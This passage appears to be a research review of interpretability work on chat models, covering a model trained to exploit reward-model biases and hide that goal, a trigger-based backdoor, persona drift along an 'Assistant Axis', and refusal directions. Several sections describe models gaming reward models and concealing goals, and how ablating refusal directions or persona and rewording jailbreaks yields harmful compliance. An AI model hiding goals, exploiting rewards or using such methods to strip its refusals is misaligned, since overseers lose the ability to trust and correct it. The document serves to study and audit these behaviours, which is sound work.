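The figures for the legal question come from 50 sampled replies, so 6% is three replies, but the drops are too large to be sampling noise. The drops may overstate what the features normally contribute, because Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than removing it.

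When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, however, the model answered "Chocolate" with only a weak path through the bias features. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics promoted the word more strongly and directly, which suggests that training had also built a fixed link from recipes to chocolate. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A trained habit could thus operate partly without the always-on features, on which untrained habits depended heavily.

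An always-on feature can therefore affect replies only when a cue triggers it, and it may still be harmful. Most questions contain no suitable cue, so a tester could read many ordinary replies from this model without seeing the bias, even though the bias features were active in every chat. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors look for a model's most ingrained characteristics in whatever is tied to the chat format. Some of what they find will be harmless. In the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for the Assistant activate features for being unable to answer, and recognizing a familiar subject suppresses those features. Anthropic also found that a system prompt casting the model as a preschool student strengthens "I don't know" features.

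It is unclear how often training produces features like these. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The trained model also acted on held-back biases and hid its goal. They ranked the latents of a public SAE by total activity on the assistant token and inspected the top 20. One was active on descriptions of the biases in the documents and on the tokens where the model applied a bias, such as a needless decimal place, an unrequested film recommendation or a call to vote.

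This triggered pattern seems to contradict the earlier result, but the replication could have missed a constant feature. The public SAE had never been trained on the invented documents, and in the original Llama model the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so the SAE might have no latent for the concept of reward-model biases. The two models were also trained differently. The replication shows that a model can have one feature that activates when any of many exploits occurs, but it leaves open whether something more constant lies behind that feature.

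### Why training favors a constant shift

Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the bias features to be active in every chat. Their best guess is that when training rewarded the model for acting on the biases, tying them to the Assistant was the simplest mechanism available.

A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the model would answer one training example best if its activation moved by (4, 1), and another if it moved by (4, −1). Before training, the squared error on each is 4² + 1² = 17. Adding the constant (4, 0) to both reduces it to 1. To remove the remaining error, the model would have to tell the two examples apart. The more the examples have in common, the more of the error a constant can remove.

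Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, write the change that training makes to an activation as a sum of this kind:

change on input *x* = *μ* + *ν*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the same for every input, and *ν*(*x*) varies with the input and averages zero. When the training answers are all alike, moving *μ* lowers the error on every example, while improving *ν* requires fitting many different inputs. They offer this as motivation, not as a proven result.

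If every example in such training is a chat, a shift added to all text reduces the training error as much as one added only in chats, so the training does not discourage the shift from spreading beyond chats. The hidden-goal model learned a shift that depends on the chat format, perhaps because it already had features for that format that could switch the bias features on.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose examples shared a theme but never stated it. In one task, the model had to choose either always the risky option or always the safe one, and was later asked whether it was risky or safe. The researchers trained only a small add-on to one layer, so they could measure exactly what the training added to the activations. They compared the added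 vectors on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a description of the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors lay along the same line, including pairs with one vector from each text.

The strength along that direction could still vary, so the result is better evidence for a constant direction than for a constant strength. But when Wang and colleagues trained a single fixed vector in place of the add-on, the model did as well or better on most tasks. For the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the added direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

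One of their tasks was a backdoor, in which the model had to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. A single vector, added to the last token of every prompt whether or not the trigger was there, was enough to produce this behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. Attention offers an explanation. How much a token draws on an earlier one depends on the match between a vector from the current token, the query *q*, and one from the earlier token, the key *k*. In simplified form, a constant *s* added to the query changes the match like this:

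(*q* + *s*) · *k* = *q* · *k* + *s* · *k*

The extra term is large only if some earlier token has a key that points along *s*. If the trigger has such a key, the constant makes the last token attend to the trigger when the prompt contains it, and changes little otherwise. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in all layers, and the backdoor stopped working. In the hidden-goal model, the constant feature and the cue both feed into a third feature, whereas here the constant changes which earlier tokens the model attends to. In both cases, the change is permanent but its effect depends on the prompt.

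*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained models for reasoning by adjusting only constant vectors, and the results fell short of full training. The suggested reason is that the same vector is added to every token, which may limit what it can do.

### Traces on unrelated text

If constant shifts are an easy solution, training on one narrow subject should also change a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the comparison of 33 narrowly trained models described earlier, found such changes on the first tokens of ordinary web pages. An AI agent that saw the changes but could not question the model identified the broad subject of the training for 82% of the models. When it could also ask the model five questions, it recovered most of the details for 30%, compared with 1% for an agent that could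 ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations.

The trace extended beyond the first few tokens, although later positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information. In a harder test on ten models trained on false facts, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model from which the narrow training had started. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well, but the agent did about equally well. Training on documents about baking or an abortion vote had evidently left a stronger trace in the activations on web text than all of the chat training had.

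Mixing in other data weakens the trace, but it can also weaken what the model learns. The researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, one web text for every ten documents was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Two other small models lost the trace more gradually and kept more of what they had learned. In one of them, some relevant words remained readable even at the highest ratio of web texts to documents.

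These results fit the account of training given above, because a constant shift no longer lowers the error on every example once the examples stop sharing a subject. They also suggest that post-training an ordinary assistant could produce a constant shift that encodes the chat format and the character who replies, but not any one topic. The format and character stay the same throughout that training, while the subjects vary widely.

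Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads both images and text, with versions of it trained on medical, food or satellite images. They measured the average shift in activations relative to the size of the activations. Averaged over the three subjects, the shift was 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with random noise. Because the shift was about as large without a real picture, it cannot be a response to what the picture shows. It was strongest in later layers and at the start of the assistant's reply.

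The shift affected the model's behavior. On a general test of image understanding, medical training cut accuracy from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting 60% of the shift while the model ran raised accuracy to 45.7%, recovering about half of the loss. Subtracting all of it lowered accuracy to 24.8%, below where it started, so the trained model apparently relied on part of the shift. Subtracting the shift from the other two subjects only lowered accuracy, and random vectors gave no reliable improvement.

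All the models had the shift, but the same correction recovered 46% of the loss in a second family of models and only 2% in a third, Llama-3.2-V. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models take in images. Llama-3.2-V keeps visual information on a separate path, where a constant in the residual stream has less chance to interfere.

By step 250 of 10,000 steps of medical training, the shift's direction already had a similarity of 0.51 with its final direction. The model's loss of sensitivity to images leveled off within about 1,000 steps, but the shift kept growing, to 2.6 times its size at that point. The shift's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect. Replacing half of the medical examples with general ones barely reduced the shift, a less encouraging result than the one for text. Directly penalizing the average shift during training made it 20 to 64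 times smaller.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model trained to describe activations in plain language to interpret how two models' activations differ. When given the difference between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, the describing model named the word in most cases. The method has not been applied to models with broad or unknown training. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that no hidden behavior exists, since Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a model can have a hidden behavior that leaves no readable trace when it processes ordinary text.

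### Latents found only in the chat model

Chat training covers too many subjects for one average difference to describe its effect. Crosscoders, which reconstruct two models' activations with a shared dictionary, can split the change into many latents. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat-format tokens.

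Researchers tested how much the chat-format tokens matter by giving the chat model's upper layers the chat model's own activations at those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the real chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the chat-only latents at every token, or slightly closer. Much of what makes the model behave like an assistant therefore passes through a few tokens that occur in every chat.

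A latent can be active on format tokens without being active in every chat, and many of the examples that Minder and colleagues describe depend on the chat's content. One refusal latent had a strength of 47.9 after the user wrote "I really don't like french people!" and zero after a question about building a bomb, to which other refusal latents respond. Another reached 57.1 when the user asked the model "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" A third is active when the user states something false. Latents like these store information about the conversation's content on the format tokens. By contrast, the format alone is enough to activate the bias features of the hidden-goal model.

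The label "chat-only" needs care for another reason besides the false positives described in the previous section. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed that the result depends on how the sparsity penalty treats a latent's two directions. Suppose that a concept is equally strong in both models and each direction has length 1. If the penalty adds the lengths, it is 1 + 1 = 2 for one shared latent, the same as for two separate latents with one direction each. If it treats the two directions as one long vector, it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, for the shared latent, so it favors sharing. With this second penalty, their crosscoder found no exclusive latents.

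Dictionary size can also affect activation density. In a simulation with known features, exclusive and shared latents differed in density when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. An unusual density in a chat-only latent may therefore reflect the dictionary rather than how persistently the model uses the concept.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that the changes from narrow training are small and add little to the reconstruction error, so common features shared by both models take up the limited number of latents that can be active at once. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared and requires those latents alone to predict the difference between the two models. The reconstruction formula in the paper has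 no bias terms, so latents have to represent any constant difference between the models. In ten narrowly trained models, the method found latents that strengthened or weakened the trained behavior when the researchers steered with them. It did about as well as the simpler method of averaging activation differences.

None of this distinguishes a concept that chat training created from an older concept that is now active in new places, a limitation that Minder and colleagues acknowledge. The main bias feature seems to be an older concept. The model could have learned it from the invented documents before the later training on chats connected it to the Assistant. A list of new concepts might leave it out, even though the change in when it is active is what makes it important.

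Barez and colleagues describe a method meant to isolate the features that training introduces. It takes an SAE from the original model and trains it further in stages, adding the new model and the new data separately before combining them. A feature counts as introduced by the training only if it first appears when the new model processes the new data. A constant shift that also shows up on ordinary text would not count, because it would already appear when the new model processed the old data. Following the same latents through training and measuring how much their activity changes may work better. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes such a comparison, which OpenAI researchers had used on models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. It starts by selecting the latents whose activity differs most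 between the original and trained models, so it could pick out an old feature that has become active in every chat.

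## How strongly the Assistant persona is represented from one conversation to the next

The same model can sound like a careful assistant in one conversation and like a mystic in another. The chat format cannot explain this difference because it appears in every chat. Studying the difference requires a measure of how strongly the model represents the Assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Assistant Axis* from the activations of three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

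### Building the Assistant Axis

They began with 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers in its default persona, with a neutral system prompt or none.

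A judge model then separated answers in which the model fully played the role from those in which it still identified as an AI. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of those answers. The axis is a difference of averages:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the fully role-played vectors

A reply with a higher projection on this axis is closer to the default persona. The projection is an average over the whole reply, so it does not show whether the persona is equally strong on every token.

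The idea for this subtraction came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other leading components.

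The Assistant Axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The main way these characters differ is therefore roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction because the first component may not measure this resemblance in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly distinguish Assistant-like roles from others.

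Much of the axis existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the chat model's answers, the base model's first component had a similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. Both models read the same text, so this shows that the base model represents the difference between such characters, not that it would play the Assistant unprompted. The researchers also steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions more often described a therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI later.

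### How much of an activation concerns the persona

The components of this persona space together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 Assistant replies from real chats. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure.

This is a share of variance, which can differ from the amount of persona in an activation. The same directions may also carry tone or subject matter, which would make the share too high. But any part of the persona that is identical in all replies adds nothing to the variance, so the share omits it. The axis is a difference of averages, so it too measures departures from the default better than the total amount of persona.

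### Drift within a conversation

Lu and colleagues studied how the projection changes over a conversation by having another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Five invented users with 20 topics each gave 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long. The model under study received no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user, so that the result would not depend on any one of them.

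In coding and writing conversations, the projection mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it moved well away from that range in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most when discussing whether AI has subjective experience. People checked the transcripts, but the users were simulated, and real users may behave differently.

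*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in individual latents of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B. Two latents helped separate immersed storytelling and role-play from ordinary assistance. In default chats, one was active in 7.7% of samples and the other in 4.3%. The second latent's share rose to 23% for one set of messages expressing stress and 16% for one expressing anger. Some of the replies became theatrical, with stage directions. Gemma switched to this style immediately, whereas Llama-3.1-8B shifted over several turns.

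### Does each message set the persona afresh?

Lu and colleagues found that drift is closer to a response to the latest message than a gradual slide. They converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that capture their meaning, then used these to predict the model's next position on the axis. The vectors accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and low after emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and pressure to reflect on its own workings.

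Taken at face value, this means that the model takes up its position again at every turn, with little memory of where it was. The researchers attach a caveat: what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. A rough calculation shows that the caveat matters. Suppose that the latest message alone determined the position, and that successive messages were unrelated. The change between two replies would have twice the variance of a single position, but the latest message would explain no more of it than before:

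R² for the change = R² for the position ÷ 2

That would give about 0.27 to 0.39, well above the observed 0.10. The messages must therefore have depended on the earlier conversation. A despairing message tends to follow another, so both replies have low projections and the change between them is small. The latest message may predict the position so well partly because it is correlated with the earlier messages.

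In one case study, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and its projection fell. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. The latest request clearly mattered, but the projection did not fully reset at every turn, since it took several explanations to recover.

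Asking the same question after different conversations is a cleaner test. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, but they measured behavior, not activations. They copied long working sessions with coding agents at various points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. In one example, a model asked about its favorite programming language denied having preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

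On five questions of this kind, with answers rated from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. The latest message was the same in both conditions, so the earlier conversation must have made the difference. The shift did not build up slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after a single step, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift within 1,500 steps. Across 57 sessions on one newer model, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect, so the kind of material seems to matter more than the particular history.

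These results only slightly qualify the finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona. Five judge models' estimates of the average shift across the 57 sessions differed even in direction, ranging from −0.12 to +0.17. Naming a favorite language is also a small departure from that persona, and answers to questions about identity stayed close to fully assistant-like.

The shift in manner may also involve something that the Assistant Axis does not capture. In Qwen 3 32B, Ding and colleagues steered activations until their projection onto the axis recovered, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like. They did not check whether steering made the text less fluent, so the steering itself may have degraded the answers.

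### Assigned personas fade towards the default

If long conversations weakened any persona a model started with, a model told to play someone else should lose that character too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven models with eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each at ten points from beginning to end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

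The models gradually lost their assigned characters' knowledge, style and consistency. Their answers to a personality questionnaire became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave with no character assigned. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a character from the model without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept their characters better, but not completely.

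The character faded faster when the user asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed the character. Every dialogue fit within the models' context windows, so the instruction to play the character was still in the input. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes it. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token description of the character would receive 20% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.4% in one of 50,000. Real attention is far from even, but Li and colleagues had earlier found that models attended less to the system prompt as a dialogue went on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues observed significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

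Those studies of fading measured behavior, while *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured the activations of a model instructed to play the user. Over 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the projection of these activations onto a direction for the user role declined under all four kinds of instruction tested. Giving the simulated user an age and other demographic details raised the average projection, but the decline was steeper.

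A model playing a vampire moves towards the Assistant while it answers requests for recipes, and a model that starts as the Assistant moves away while a user describes their despair. A simpler explanation than conversation length, which alone cannot account for both shifts, is that each subject draws the model towards the sort of character who usually talks about it. System prompts and post-training only weakly keep the model in its starting persona. Recipes and code draw it towards the Assistant, so the default persona looks steadier than an assigned one in everyday use.

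### The Assistant in 31 languages

All measurements on the axis described above used English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) constructed the axis again in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. A language model translated the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations.

The cosine similarity between the English axis and those for other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains little of the difference between languages, since the axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. The similarity between two Swahili runs was lower, at 0.886, but correcting for the noise in both languages would raise Swahili's similarity to English only to 0.378 ÷ √(0.886 × 0.969), or about 0.41.

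Similarity to English followed the amount of text available in each language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. The correlation was 0.77. The length of the axis, meaning the distance between the default persona and the role-played average, followed it even more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also built persona directions by another method, which compares the Assistant with five very different characters:

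| Average for languages with | Much web text | A medium amount | Little web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity of axis to English | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| similarity to English, other method | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| length of direction, other method | 17.5 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| answers fully in the assigned role | 82% | 68% | 38% |

Both methods give the same ordering, but the second shows more agreement between languages, so the size of the difference depends on the method. The link with web text remained after the researchers accounted for how much each language's vocabulary resembles English and how finely the tokenizer splits its words. The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. These results don't establish that scarce text causes the differences, because Qwen's training data is not public.

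The default persona's position on the axis also varied by language. Activation capping, a method for keeping a model in its default persona, raises any projection that falls below a threshold. Yoo and colleagues used the English axis and a threshold set on English replies. They found that the default state was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and it tended to be lower in languages with less web text. Capping tuned in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all the other languages.

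To find out whether the differences affect behavior, the researchers steered the model while it responded to 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Every request came with a jailbreak instruction to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with the harmful request in 51% of cases. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to as little as 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%.

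Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. Steering towards the Assistant also worked slightly better with the language's own axis, but the advantage was statistically clear only at the weakest setting, where it was 1.8 points. These effects are small given how much the axes differ, so the part that each language's axis shares with the English one seems to account for most of the steering effect.

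### Weaker, or in a different place?

A language may have a low projection on the English axis because the Assistant differs less from other characters in that language, or because it differs as much as in English but partly along another direction. Suppose the step from role-play to the Assistant is (5, 0) in English, (3, 0) in one invented language and (3, 4) in another. Both invented languages have a projection of 3 on the English axis. The step is shorter than the English one in the first language, but in the second it has the same length, 5.

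Chinese resembles the second case. Its axis has a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest among languages with plenty of web text, but it is the longest of all 31, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English. It extends about 17.5 along the English axis (its length times the similarity) and about 22 at right angles to it, so measuring only along the English axis would miss most of what separates the Assistant from other characters in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include a rule-following component, because Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese, but they did not test this.

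In languages with little web text, the axis is shorter than in English and points in a different direction. The shorter length may not mean that the Assistant is weaker, because it also depends on the role-played characters. If the model plays a Swahili shaman less vividly than an English one, the average for the characters moves closer to the average for the Assistant, even if the Assistant stays the same. This is plausible, because the model fully took on its role in only 38% of answers in these languages. That low rate is also some evidence against the suggestion that the model's default state in these languages is already close to role-play, since a model in that state might be expected to take on a role more easily.

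Yoo and colleagues showed that the default state itself varies between languages. The less web text a language has, the less its default activation resembles the English one, and the shorter the activation vector is. But a default activation contains everything the model represents about the language and the reply, not only the persona. If writing in Tamil shifted every activation down the English axis by the same amount, the Tamil default state could fall below the English threshold without being any closer to Tamil role-play. To distinguish a weaker persona from such a shift, researchers would have to compare the default state with role-play within each language, using characters that the model plays equally well in both.

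The axes are still recognizably related. Even Swahili's similarity of 0.378 is well above the zero expected for unrelated directions, and when the researchers translated each axis into words, the top term was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

### What remains of the Assistant during role-play

Because the axis contrasts the Assistant with role-played characters, it cannot show how much of the Assistant those characters keep. Danilov and colleagues examined individual latents to find out. They gave Gemma-3-4B emotional messages and had it reply as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In a third setting, it wrote stories about other people.

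Steering with six latents made the characters behave more like the Assistant, for example by offering help or reassurance. On average, these latents were active in 82% of the default samples and 57% of the role-play samples. For each character, at least one of the six was active in nearly every sample. A latent for being an AI or a language model was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In the stories, the latents for the Assistant's traits were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

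The choice of chats and latents limits what we can conclude from these percentages. Every message in the chats was emotional, so a latent for comforting the user may have been active because the user needed comfort. To be included, a latent had to be active in at least 40% of samples at some position, which favors high percentages. The researchers also discarded latents that were about equally common in all settings, so any feature that stays on regardless of who is speaking would have been excluded.

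Even so, a model can have a low projection on the Assistant Axis while still representing much of the Assistant. Latents that stay active while the model plays a janitor are present on both sides of the subtraction that defines the axis, so they partly cancel. When a chat model is speaking, whether as itself or as a character, the persona therefore appears to be represented to some degree all the time. How strongly depends on the subject and the conversation so far, and the direction depends partly on the language. Most of the Assistant's latents become inactive in stories, because the model is writing about characters instead of speaking as one.

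## Refusal: triggered by harm, on by default for ignorance

The Assistant persona is present to some degree whenever a chat model speaks, but it refuses few requests. It may decline because a request is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer, and these two kinds of refusal seem to work in opposite ways. Harmful content has to turn refusal on, whereas declining for lack of knowledge can be the default, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku, until a familiar subject turns it off.

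### How researchers find the refusal direction

Much of the work on refusal builds on a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the format tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For one layer and one of these tokens, the candidate direction is a difference of averages:

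*r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Repeating this for every layer and every such token gave many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on separate prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and produced it when added, without otherwise changing the model much. They chose the direction for its effect on behavior, so it may not be the one that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

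Ablating the chosen direction suppressed refusals in all 13 models, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Llama 2 7B could still refuse requests with the direction removed, especially when given its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. It gave harmful help in 22.6% of test cases with that prompt and in 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model could still follow instructions, including an instruction to be careful.

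What the method reveals about harmless prompts is limited. Harmful prompts always have the higher average projection, because the direction runs from one average to the other:

average projection of harmful − average projection of harmless = length of *r*

Average projections of 6 and 4 give the same length, 2, as averages of 2 and 0. The method shows only that harmless prompts project lower, so refusal could still be active on them.

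Ablation provides some indirect evidence, because removing the direction should damage harmless replies if they rely on it heavily. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic stayed within 1.5 points of the original. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in all five by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The direction may therefore play a small role outside harmful requests.

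### Several directions, one behavior

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions with this effect, using optimization instead of averaging. They also found cones, which are sets of such directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. They showed that two directions at right angles can still interact, since changing one may alter what the other does in later layers.

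The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* come from 11 sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer. Some prompts are harmful, while others lack necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and the safety directions grouped separately from most of the directions for missing information or abilities.

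Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse, but also 93–100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. One direction produced reminders that the model is not human, and others produced moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions revealed more difference between them than adding them did. Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other categories. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. This difference between adding and removing would make sense if the directions share a common part. Adding a large amount of any one direction also moves the activation along the shared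 part, whereas removing one leaves others that can still produce refusals.

SAE latents support this explanation. A small group of latents was associated with refusal across many categories, and a larger group was specific to one or a few categories, such as legal disclaimers. But the researchers read the latents only at the token before the reply, so the shared group may reflect the decision to refuse more than the reasons for it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a finer separation in the same model, where ablating latents aligned with one category's direction selectively reduced refusal in that category.

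Some refusal features may activate only when others fail. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Counting how often such a feature is active in normal use would make it look irrelevant, even though it serves as a backup.

### Recognizing harm and declining

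*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compares activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the format tokens, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. So when the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations grouped with those for other harmful instructions at the first position and with those for accepted instructions at the second.

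Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test to tell them apart. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

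Zhao and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. A reader of their online summary pointed out that "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a word of refusal, so a direction that only promotes such words would produce the same result whatever the model's judgment. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly. The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction, which pushed the answer away from the usual wording of a refusal.

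Lindsey and colleagues traced how harm features connect to refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, are active mostly in ordinary text. They feed into features for harmful requests in general, which are active mostly in chats and in turn activate refusal features. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate dangers, and that later training connects them to a general concept of a harmful request.

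In one example, the user asks for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with two household products. The model will advertise either product alone, but refuses to advertise the combination because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The model has to combine two harmless subjects into a harmful one before it can refuse, so matching single words against a list of dangers could not trigger this refusal.

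*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found the same order in two open chat models. Harm and refusal had separate sets of SAE latents, and changing the harm latents affected the refusal latents.

Refusal features can also influence replies that contain no refusal. At Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually represented the right answer even when it gave the wrong one.

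The researchers traced this to a feature that is usually active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative. It interacted with features for harmful phrases and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement, so the effect appeared only after post-training. In these preliminary results, a triggered refusal feature distorted an answer instead of preventing it.

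### Following the signal into the reply

If refusal depends on a trigger, it matters whether the trigger can still work once the model has started to answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed both directions from the prompt into the reply, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the reply, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and computed new directions:

harmfulness in replies = average of harmful replies − average of harmless replies

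refusal in replies = average of refusals − average of harmful replies

In a late layer of Llama, ordinary harmful requests activated both prompt directions and harmless requests activated neither. The comparison used differences in projection, so "neither" again describes a position relative to other prompts. Successful jailbreaks departed from this pattern in different ways:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both during the reply |
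|---|---|---|---|
| assigned persona | active | suppressed | strongly active |
| reworded request | suppressed | active | strongly active |
| request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderately active |

The refusal direction was active on the reworded requests, but the model complied anyway, so a high projection on that direction does not guarantee a refusal. The last column shows that the model came to represent its own output as harmful even when it had not represented the request that way, though evidently too late to change the reply. Chua and colleagues measured each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, so the table does not show how long the signal lasted.

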